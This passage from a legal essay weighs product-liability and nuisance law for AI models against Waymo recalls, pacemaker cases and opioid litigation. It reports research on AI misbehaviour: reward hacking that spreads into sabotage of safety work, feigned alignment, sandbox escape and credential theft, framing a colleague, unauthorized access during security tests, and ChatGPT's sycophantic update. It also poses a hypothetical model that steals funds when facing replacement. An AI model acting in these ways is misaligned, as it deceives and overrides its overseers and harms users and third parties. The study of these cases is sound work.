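American vehicle-safety law relies much more heavily on recalls. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 defines safety as protection of the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" due to a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. A manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and fix it free of charge, even if nobody has sued or been hurt.

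Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, at least on ordinary two-way roads. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. A news report about this one incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. The agency's opening file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), records no crashes or injuries and describes the problem as "traffic safety violations". Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

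Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted on 10 December. Its engineers had designed the software to avoid blocking certain vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 they released a new version that predicted other road users' intentions differently. This version sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to get it out of the way.

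Nobody at Waymo intended this. Both aims were sensible, but the software prioritized the wrong one. The error is similar to what Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting, though smaller and harmless-sounding. The same kind of fault led to a July 2026 recall after Waymo cars had driven into freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo attributed these incidents partly to the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

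The school-bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated on the recall form that 100% of them had the defect. It knew of no collisions and 12 traffic citations, all from a period of about seven weeks. The fleet must have driven about 14 million miles in that time, so each car would have passed many school buses correctly. Waymo recalled the software even after its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

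Waymo has acted on even less. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company took four days to decide to recall 3,791 vehicles after one car, with nobody inside, drove into a flooded stretch of road.

These recalls are weaker precedents than the pacemaker judgment in that Waymo chose to make them, and no court had to decide whether the behavior was a defect. When a manufacturer contests a recall, the government may need to show more than a single event. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle part is defective if it is subject to a "significant number of failures" in normal operation. The court told judges to consider how important the part is for safe driving, so the number need not be large for something like a brake, though it presumably can't be zero.

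The school-bus problem also turned out to be hard to fix. Waymo had updated every car by 17 November 2025, but most of the violations that NHTSA knows of happened after that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and in one of them a student was crossing the street at the time. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. (The agency has a separate investigation into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to Waymo, the child had minor injuries, as NHTSA (2026) records.)

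### Every copy of a model is from the same batch

The series argument suits AI models better than pacemakers. Most of the recalled pacemakers had seals that would hold, but doctors couldn't tell which. Copies of an AI model have identical weights. If one copy would seize other people's computers in a given situation, every other copy with the same instructions and tools very probably would too. Proving the fault in one copy is close to proving it in all of them, as with the 100% figure in Waymo's recall.

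A court would still have to decide where the series ends. In the hip case, a thinner wall was enough to put a lining in a different group, so a developer might argue that a model with access to a company's bank account is a different product from the same model in a chat window. The argument has some merit, because the first can do things that the second can't. A developer could argue even more easily that a model's successor is a new product, although both may come from much the same training. Waymo defined its recall by software version and by whether a car could drive without a human, and a similar definition would probably work for models.

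A catastrophically misaligned model also has an abnormal potential for damage, more so than any pacemaker. It is less clear whether the people in danger count as vulnerable users, since most of them would not be users. But the appeal court in the hip case asked whether suspicion alone is a good enough reason to remove the product, and that is a sensible question to ask about a model. If engineers had solid grounds to suspect that a model would take over computers when it got the chance, most people would want it withdrawn without waiting for a takeover to confirm the suspicion.

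The importer of the pacemakers could count failures and NHTSA could point to a traffic law, but solid grounds of either kind are often hard to get for an AI model.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose one in 4,000 ordinary pacemakers fails over some period, and a bad series fails at twenty times that rate, or one in 200. Among 28,000 patients, ordinary pacemakers would fail 7 times and the bad series 140 times. People could notice this difference without understanding the seal. Even a group of hospitals following only 2,000 patients would expect 10 failures from the bad series, compared with less than one from ordinary pacemakers.

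Suppose an AI model does office work well but has a dangerous tendency. If it controls a company's payments and learns that the company is about to replace it and that no one is watching, it moves the money elsewhere and causes $1 billion of damage. These conditions occur together once in 10 billion tasks. Before release, the developer tests the model on 100,000 tasks that resemble ordinary use, and nothing goes wrong. The tests had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the dangerous situation. The developer would need to run about 30 billion tasks for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

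A perfectly safe model would also have passed all 100,000 tests. Comparing failure rates, as the expert did in the pacemaker case, is useless here because both models have a measured rate of zero. Yet if customers give the tested model 100 million tasks a day, it will encounter the dangerous situation about once every 100 days.

The model is still defective under the risk-utility test. Its expected harm is 10 cents per task, or $10 million a day, so any safeguard that removes the tendency and costs less than that is worth adding. A jury that knew these numbers could do the calculation as easily as it could for the toaster, but nobody knows them before the first theft, which costs $1 billion.

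The developer's better option is to stage the dangerous situation rather than wait for it. If the model takes the money in 90 of 100 staged trials, that is good evidence of a fault. This is like putting a pacemaker seal in an oven to see how it ages. But the result shows only how often the model steals once the situation has arisen, not how often the situation arises in real offices, and the model might behave differently if it can tell that the office is fake. The pacemaker figures avoided both problems because the failures had happened in real patients. The developer also has to think of the situation before staging it, which is harder than listing the ways a seal might fail because an AI agent could face many more situations.

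Waymo didn't need an estimate of this kind. Passing a stopped school bus is illegal however rarely it happens, and whether or not a child is nearby. The traffic rule already contains a judgment that the act is too dangerous, so one clear violation can justify an investigation without any calculation of expected harm. For the worst things an AI agent might do, such as stealing money or breaking into computers, rules exist as well, but they are criminal laws written for people, and they generally apply to what somebody has done or tried to do. They don't give an inspector a standard for a model that only would do it. (Some recent AI statutes try to supply one.)

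A rare trigger would also make it hard to check whether a recall had worked. Waymo's violations continued after its fix, so NHTSA could see that the fix might have failed. If the developer of the office model retrained it and then saw no thefts for a month, that would be little evidence that the retraining had worked, because even the unrepaired model would usually commit none in a month.

### The injuries that each route still needs

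In the pacemaker case, the insurer could prove a defect without showing that either device had malfunctioned or hurt anyone, though it did rely on failures in other people's pacemakers. The devices were still defective only because of what a failure could do to a patient. Liability also still required an injury, but the courts counted the replacement surgery as one.

That last step will rarely help with an AI model. A company that stops using a model it no longer trusts loses time and money, but nobody needs surgery. The new European directive's exclusions for companies and for purely financial losses would block most claims of this kind, so a court could accept that every copy of a model is defective and still have no claimant. American courts have mostly been even less receptive to people who sue before they are hurt.

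Vehicle-safety law also doesn't require an injury before it applies. Waymo had to report and repair the defect although it had injured nobody, and the evidence consisted of traffic violations. Injury matters only in the definition of a defect, which requires an unreasonable risk of accidents, deaths or injuries. A definition of catastrophic misalignment would need to treat injury the same way. However, a recall compensates nobody, and it depends on a manufacturer or a regulator deciding to act. The 1966 Act also applies only to vehicles and their equipment.

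A recall works best when the manufacturer can still reach the product. Waymo owned every car it recalled and updated them all within two weeks. A developer that runs a model on its own computers could act at least as fast. A developer that has published the weights for anyone to download is in a worse position than the pacemaker importer, which knew which doctors to write to.

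## A research model with harmful tendencies and no victims

The pacemakers had failed in other patients, and Waymo's cars had broken a traffic law on public streets. But researchers sometimes find a dangerous tendency in an AI model before it leaves the laboratory, when there are no failures to count and no victims. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a well-documented example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

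### From cheating on tests to sabotage

AI companies teach models to program by setting them coding problems and rewarding them when automatic tests pass. A model can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. MacDiarmid's team took a model that had only learned to predict text, gave it information about a few ways to cheat, and trained it on coding problems from Anthropic's training program that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also got worse on all six of their tests for misalignment, although they had never trained it to do anything worse than cheat.

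In 12% of trials, the model tried to sabotage coding work the researchers gave it on a safety project. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about how to look well-behaved while pursuing other aims.

The team then gave the model ordinary safety training, which uses ratings of conversations to make a model helpful and harmless. This made it behave well in similar conversations, but it was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced the same pattern on a smaller scale in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, one in five of which was for a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

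Dubiński's team also tried to repair a model that had learned to write insecure code, by training it on 10,000 examples of good conversation. Harmful answers almost disappeared from the standard tests, but they were about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the instructions asked for answers formatted as code. That rate is still low, but a company that ran only the standard tests would have thought the problem was gone.

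Two other groups have repeated the Anthropic experiment on models that anyone can download. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got mixed results at the UK's AI Security Institute. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can get its role expanded by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. One small model framed the colleague in 65% of trials, and a second run of the same training produced a model that did so in 39%. Two models from OpenAI never learned to cheat under those conditions. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a larger model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. It became more misaligned in the runs where it learned to cheat, but not when they repaired the loopholes and trained it again. The effect therefore isn't limited to Anthropic's models,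 though its size depends on the model and partly on chance.

The wider misalignment may be easy to prevent. MacDiarmid's team found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of it, and Jose and Stastny confirmed this. But they note that Golechha's team saw no measurable benefit, and Dubiński's team found that a model trained with similar instructions can still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training.

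Anthropic has since repeated the exercise with a much more capable model. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company trained "Hacker-Opus" on many of its real training tasks that were open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its closed environment, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. Anthropic's researchers consider the model a plausible proxy for what a real training run might produce without their precautions against cheating.

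But they knew what they were looking for. An earlier Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), tested whether people could find a fault without being told what it was. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then gave four teams three days to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer can, and it failed. A person who suspected that a commercial model had such a fault would usually be in the fourth team's position. A lawsuit could force the developer to hand over its training data, but only once a court had agreed to hear the case.

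### A specification as the intended design

In the literal legal sense, Anthropic's research model was not defective. The researchers made it to see what would happen, and an engineer who cuts a car's brake lines for a crash test has not made a defective car. Anthropic also never sold it, and product liability requires a sale or distribution. A more useful case is a company that does the same thing by accident and sells the resulting model.

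The risk-utility test would probably cover that company's model, since a version trained on repaired tests is an obvious safer design. But the manufacturing test is more attractive for latent misalignment because it only compares the product with its intended design, without estimating how likely or severe the harm is. A behavior specification might supply that intended design.

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, the company describes the character and judgment it wants from the model, sets a few absolute prohibitions, and asks the model to put safety first when aims conflict, which mainly means not undermining appropriate human oversight. OpenAI first published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in 2024. It rules out goals such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating resources for their own sake.

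A model that sabotages safety research clearly departs from what Anthropic asks for. Proving this requires no victim, because an expert with the right access could have compared the model's behavior with Anthropic's specification on the day training finished. If courts accepted that specification as the intended design, the misaligned model would be defective in the same way as the fractured Coca-Cola bottle on the shelf.

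Ramakrishnan doubts that AI malfunctions count as manufacturing defects, because lawyers generally understand these as flaws in a particular unit rather than a whole product line, and a model's flaw is in every copy. However, the Restatement requires only that a product depart from its intended design. If a factory used the wrong steel for a month, everything it made that month would have a manufacturing defect. Training runs can also vary, as they did when Golechha's team followed the same recipe twice. If the recipe is the design, each run is a batch that can be defective even when the recipe is good.

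The objection that a constitution isn't really a blueprint is harder to answer. A toaster's blueprint gives the wattage and the thickness of the casing, and a factory can follow it exactly and still make a dangerous toaster. If the manufacturer added a promise to the blueprint that the toaster would never burn anyone, every burn would prove a manufacturing defect, and a separate law of design defects would be unnecessary. A constitution is more like that promise than like the rest of the blueprint, because it describes results and nobody can work out a model's weights from it.

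But makers of ordinary products also specify results. If a rope rated for one ton breaks at half a ton, a buyer doesn't need the factory's drawings to show that it is faulty. Some parts of a behavior specification resemble the rope's rating. An expert can test whether a model undermines human oversight, but can't easily test whether it has good judgment. A court could reasonably use the specific prohibitions as a standard and ignore the rest.

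It would also have to decide how many lapses make a defect. Every model breaks its specification sometimes, and both companies admit that theirs don't fully match the documents. Admitting this is no defense to a manufacturing claim, but if one lapse in a million conversations is enough, every model on the market is defective. Texas also requires that the departure make the product unreasonably dangerous, which would exclude rudeness and bad jokes. But that requirement would bring back the need to estimate harm, which the manufacturing test was attractive for avoiding.

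### Bad training data as bad steel

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) suggests looking at the materials instead of the result. If the product is the finished set of numbers that turns inputs into outputs, training data is like a raw material, and bad data is like bad steel. Developers would be strictly liable for bad data, however careful they had been. If the product also includes the training process, the data is part of the design, and developers are liable only if a reasonable alternative existed.

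Herbosch sees a compelling case for treating poor data, and perhaps inadequate training in general, as a manufacturing defect. He argues on economic grounds that developers should normally pay for the harm their systems do, except when a user knowingly took the risk or when the system greatly benefits people who don't pay for it. He concedes that no established case law supports this, and that the distinction between manufacturing and design defects seems somewhat forced for AI.

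The proposal suits reward hacking unusually well. The bad material is easy to identify because it consists of tests that a model can pass by cheating. Jose and Stastny also repaired the tests and retrained the model to show what difference the flawed tests had made, which is clearer evidence of causation than most product liability claimants have.

Other cases would be harder to decide because any large training set contains some bad examples, and even small amounts can matter. Dubiński's team found that a model trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when asked to format them as code. A court would have to decide how much bad data is too much, and the only standard available might be the developer's own. A developer that had never set a standard for its data could argue that it had trained the model as planned.

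### The problem of a weak specification

A developer could avoid manufacturing defects in much the same way by publishing a specification that requires very little. This is already partly visible in *Raine*, where, by the family's account, the chatbot was following OpenAI's instructions when it kept talking to Adam Raine. Without OpenAI's additional instruction not to encourage self-harm, the family could not have pointed to a rule that the chatbot broke.

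The test would also be hardest on the developers that set the most demanding standards for their models. Anthropic's long constitution gives a claimant many possible departures to cite, whereas a rival might publish one page asking its model to be useful. Lawyers at both companies would recommend vaguer language. Anthropic also wrote the constitution for its general-access models, so a specialized model might have no published standard.

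One of Jose and Stastny's experiments suggests that lowering the standard doesn't make a model safer. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then described cheating favorably, but once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

This is a good objection to relying on the manufacturing test alone, but not to the legal concept of defect, because a model built to a specification that allowed theft would still have a design defect. So a court could treat a breach of the specification as evidence of a defect without treating compliance as proof of safety.

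### Who could sue

If a company sold such a model and a researcher then published the test results, customers might want their money back. But American courts generally reject claims over a defect that has not appeared in the claimant's own product. In *Briehl v. General Motors* (1999), vehicle owners argued that their antilock brakes behaved in a way that would mislead drivers in an emergency, and that this reduced the vehicles' resale value. Their own brakes had worked, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal.

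Some courts are more generous to buyers who can show that they overpaid and that every unit has the fault. An AI company's customers would have a decent argument, since the model that failed in the laboratory is identical to the one they use. But their loss is only the amount they overpaid. If a million customers each got back $20, the company would pay $20 million, however much danger the model posed to everyone else.

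People who had never used the model would have even more trouble. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), about a credit-reporting company that had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 had standing (the right to bring a case in federal court) to claim damages over the false alerts. The other 6,332 lacked it because they had faced only a risk that their reports would be sent, and that risk never materialized.

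The Court accepted that a person at risk may ask for an order to prevent the harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". A bystander would struggle to meet this condition. In the earlier example of the office model, a theft was likely within a few months, but no particular company was likely to be the victim. The federal rule does not bind state courts, and some are more open to such claims, though a claimant there would still have to overcome decisions like *Briehl*.

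The main exception is medical monitoring, in which a defendant pays for check-ups before any disease appears. In *Donovan v. Philip Morris* (2009), long-term smokers without cancer asked the maker of Marlboro cigarettes to pay for chest scans. Massachusetts's highest court allowed the claim, reasoning that smoking had already changed their tissue and that scans could find cancer early enough to treat. A jury later found for the company. Many other states refuse these claims unless the claimant already has a physical injury.

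The exception rests on what a dangerous substance has done to a person's body. A business that has to pay engineers to watch a suspect model for early signs of trouble somebody else created is in a somewhat similar position, but it has lost only money. *Dillon v. Evanston Hospital* (2002), which Herbosch cites on the risk of future injury, has the same limit. Illinois's highest court let a patient recover for harm she might suffer later, but she already had a piece of catheter in her heart.

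The legal definition of a defect could therefore cover the misaligned model before its first sale, at least if courts used the specification as a standard. Almost nobody would have a claim, though, because liability generally requires an injury.

### The incentive not to look

Sharkey's argument from deterrence suggests that developers who can expect a lawsuit only after an accident should look for faults beforehand. Ramakrishnan thinks the threat of liability can have the opposite effect. A company that tests its product can point to the tests as proof of care. But the same records may help a claimant prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger, which also exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have long had this incentive to avoid testing, but regulators can order them to test. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because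 no comparable regulator exists and society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous fault, and a faulty model has a 20% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. A $2 million test would certainly reveal the fault, and fixing it would cost $100 million. Testing the model, and fixing it if necessary, would cost $12 million on average and prevent $20 million of expected harm, so the developer ought to test. But suppose victims would win in court only one time in four if there were no test records. A developer that didn't test would then expect to pay $5 million in damages, which is $7 million less than the average cost of testing and fixing.

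Strict liability would give the developer more reason to test, because victims would no longer have to prove that it was careless, but testing would save it money only if victims won more than 60% of the time. If they won half the time, the developer would expect to pay $10 million and would still save money by not testing. Victims might win often enough in cases over chatbot deaths, where families have the logs, but this is much less likely after a cyberattack by a model that anyone can download.

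Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability would solve the problem only partly at most, and suspects that it could make things worse. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, so creating evidence of causation would still be risky for a company. Evidence of guilty knowledge would still lead to larger awards. A careful company would also lose one reason to keep good records, since diligence is a defense to negligence but not to strict liability.

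Ramakrishnan discusses several laws that would penalize ignorance. A developer that loses a case could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover the harm, or had not employed competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for the same failure. In the example above, the extra damages would have to exceed $1.4 billion to make testing worthwhile, because the developer would so rarely have to pay them. Few companies could afford that on top of the original $1 billion. He doubts that penalties after the event can solve the problem, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks and let independent parties check their work before anyone is hurt.

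Anthropic's own conduct seems to count against his pessimism. The company published both of the 2025 studies, though this carried little legal risk because nobody outside had used either model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is a better counterexample because there were outsiders who might sue. In July 2026 the company searched roughly 141,000 records of its models' work and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. That search missed a fourth incident, which the company found in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

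This shows that a developer can choose to look for such incidents, but not that most will. Anthropic made its first disclosure days after OpenAI revealed a similar incident, when such failures were already in the news. It found the fourth incident only while assembling records for METR, the independent evaluator, so the prospect of outside review seems to have helped bring it to light.

How much such a review can find depends on its terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's account of its misalignment risks. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and they expect different terms in future. In the 2025 audit exercise, the team without the weights or training data could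 at least question the model, but it still missed the fault. A legal duty to test would probably achieve little unless it gave outside investigators the access to weights and training data that the other three teams had.

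## The flattering ChatGPT update: small effects on many people

Anthropic's research model behaved very badly but never reached a customer. In April 2025, OpenAI released a mildly misaligned model to hundreds of millions of people. The model was sycophantic, a fault the Raines' lawyers also complain of, but most of these users had no injury to sue over. If the update made them slightly more stubborn or impulsive, few would have known.

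### Four days in April

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by scoring its replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct and whether it is safe. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an update to the GPT-4o model added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

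OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

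By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some of the company's expert testers warned that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, so it relied on the users' response and released the update, which it later described as "the wrong call". It also said that the model had failed to meet its behavior specification, the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

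### Whether the update was defective

The manufacturing test fits the update well. OpenAI had published a specification, the model departed from it, and the company admitted that it had not intended the behavior. Every user got the same model, so nobody would need to examine individual copies. An expert could have established the departure before April 24, since OpenAI's own testers partly noticed it. The main difficulty is that flattery is a matter of degree, so a court would have to decide how much counts as a departure. OpenAI wasn't measuring flattery before release.

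A plaintiff bringing a design claim could point to an unusually good alternative design, because OpenAI already had a less flattering version and went back to it within days. But the foreseeable risk would have to be a risk of injury to persons or property, which includes the risk to a user with an eating disorder but not a slightly worse decision about whether to apologize to a sister.

The consumer expectations test is hard to apply to a fault that customers like, and OpenAI's trial users liked the flattering update. A better warning might not help either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,800 people, most of whom saw a label above a chatbot that took their side in a real dispute. One label warned that the chatbot was sycophantic, and another also warned of the social harms of sycophancy. The labels changed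 what people thought of the chatbot but not its effect on them. A developer could use this result against a claim that its warnings were inadequate.

### Experiments on flattery

The best-known evidence on ordinary users comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

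The team then tested how flattering replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read a reply that either supported them or said they were wrong. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. Their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship was half a point lower, a fall of 10%. The effects in the imagined quarrels were larger, at 62% and 28%. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again.

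Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment when they published the work in *Science*, repeating the imagined quarrels with 801 new people. The effects were somewhat smaller but still clear, at 43% and 21%. It made no significant difference whether participants thought the reply came from a human or an AI.

These results have two weaknesses as evidence about the April update. None of the participants used the updated model, although the flattering chatbot in the live experiment supported users about as often as commercial models did. The researchers also told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it was not a neutral baseline. The experiment therefore measured the effect of praise compared with condemnation, and the effect compared with balanced advice is presumably smaller.

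Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng and Lee, made the fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In a three-week study of 1,364 Americans, participants discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. At the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social life than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with other people. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that one flattering chat does less damage than the 2025 figures imply, though it isn't quite a failed replication because Cheng's team had measured different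 things.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, which made 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. People with opposite leanings ended up making choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had no chatbot, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that the chatbot would push them further apart. The chatbot also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Participants seem to have used the information and discounted the flattery.

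The two economists also tested a chatbot instructed to flatter more, the closest match in any of these experiments to the April update. It brought people's choices together less than the ordinary chatbot did, but their choices were no further apart than without a chatbot.

So an unusually flattering model may be worse than a normal one but no worse than using no model at all. A developer would emphasize this in court, but it is not a complete defense. The risk-utility test compares a design with a feasible safer one, so a car with weak brakes can be defective even if its owner is better off with it than on foot. The experiments leave the size of the harm uncertain. The effects appear in some settings but not in others, and in most cases they are too small for any one person to prove.

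### Two dollars each

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Suppose, for illustration, that the update impaired each user's judgment enough to cause $2 of harm, through a purchase they shouldn't have made or a quarrel that lasted a day longer. The total harm would be $1 billion, which would roughly meet OpenAI's financial threshold for catastrophe if it all came from a single incident.

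Nobody would sue over a two-dollar loss or be able to prove it. Suppose the same model also contributes to 40 deaths or grave injuries, and a court values each at $5 million. Those families can sue, and if they all win, the developer pays $200 million. That is a sixth of the $1.2 billion in harm the model has done, counting the small losses.

Suppose the developer could have prevented all of this by delaying the release and losing $300 million in revenue. The delay would have been well worth it for society, but a developer that thinks only about damages would have seen it as a net loss of $100 million.

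The families' lawsuits over the grave cases might still protect everyone else, since the same fault causes both kinds of harm. If the lawsuits forced the developer to remove the flattery, all 500 million users would benefit. But the developer could more cheaply add safeguards to conversations about suicide, delusion and eating disorders, and leave the model as flattering as before elsewhere. That would remove most of the liability but almost none of the $1 billion.

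Lawsuits aren't the only pressure on a company. OpenAI withdrew the real update within days, without a court order, after users noticed the flattery and complained. It is less clear what would happen if a model flattered people only as much as they enjoyed. When Ibrahim's team let 500 people try three unlabeled styles of chatbot, 55% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann found some limit to this preference, since their extra-flattering chatbot was less popular than the ordinary one.

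### Public nuisance and the opioid cases

The main legal alternative for this kind of harm is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the general public shares. Traditional examples are blocking a road and polluting a river. A government usually brings the case, so there is no need to find an individual victim with a claim worth pursuing. The government also doesn't need to prove a defect. It asks the court to make the defendant end the nuisance or pay to clean it up, which lawyers call abatement.

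American states, cities and counties tried this on a large scale in lawsuits over opioid painkillers. Individual patients had often struggled in court, partly because the pills worked as designed and many who became addicted had misused them. Thousands of governments instead argued that manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies had together created an epidemic of addiction that interfered with public health.

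Oklahoma took Johnson & Johnson to trial in 2019, and the judge ordered the company to pay $465 million towards a year of abatement. In *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It reasoned that public nuisance had always dealt with local problems involving crime or land, and that selling a lawful product does not violate a right of the whole public, even if the product hurts many people. It added that Johnson & Johnson had no control over the pills once it had sold them, and that a manufacturer could otherwise be liable forever for whatever people did with its goods.

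The argument about control is much weaker for a chatbot, because OpenAI never handed ChatGPT over to anyone and replaced the model for every user in about a day. The rest of the reasoning would apply to the April update with little change. A court that doesn't think an addiction epidemic interferes with a public right is unlikely to think flattery does.

Ohio closed the same route for another reason. Two counties had won $650 million in federal court from the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart, and the appeal judges asked the Ohio Supreme Court whether state law allowed the claim. In *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2024), the court ruled that it did not. Ohio's legislature had replaced common-law product liability claims with a statute, which it later amended to cover nuisance claims about the sale of a product. The counties argued that they sought abatement, not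 compensation, but the court held that the statute displaced their claim either way.

If Ohio courts treated AI models as products, a bereaved family could sue under the statute, but a county could not sue over harm to the public at large. The statute covers death, physical injury, serious emotional distress and damage to property other than the product, but not economic loss alone, so neither kind of suit would cover the $1 billion in the illustration.

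Neither ruling binds other states, and many opioid companies preferred to settle. Johnson & Johnson and the three largest distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion nationally, including $5 billion from Johnson & Johnson, which made its offer before it won in Oklahoma.

### The social media trials of 2026

Social media is a closer comparison than opioids because the alleged fault, as with the ChatGPT update, lies in software that gives people what they seem to want. Two social media trials reached verdicts in March 2026, one about a single user and the other about a whole state.

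A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman, known in court as Kaley, who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since early childhood. Half was compensation for her depression and anxiety, and half was punitive damages (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). The jurors found by 10 votes to 2 that Meta and Google had designed the platforms negligently (Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design*). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta has appealed. The case resembles the chatbot suits in that Kaley had a diagnosis, a history of use and a claim large enough to justify nearly eight weeks of trial.

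New Mexico won its case against Meta without relying on any one victim. The state first argued that Meta had deceived the public about the safety of its platforms. A jury agreed and counted 75,000 instances of young people relying on deceptive claims, which led to a civil penalty of $5,000 per instance, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the public nuisance claim without a jury. On August 6 he ruled that Meta had substantially contributed to a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers and ordered it to pay $567 million into an abatement fund.

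Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*, a commentary for an association of privacy professionals, that this comparison answers the objection that other platforms also contribute to the crisis, since a factory is still liable when other factories pollute the same river. This is an advantage over product liability, in which each claimant has to trace an injury to the defendant's product. The crisis also has causes unrelated to social media. To address those, the judge relied on a separate rule of injury law, that a defendant has to take victims as it finds them, even if they were already fragile.

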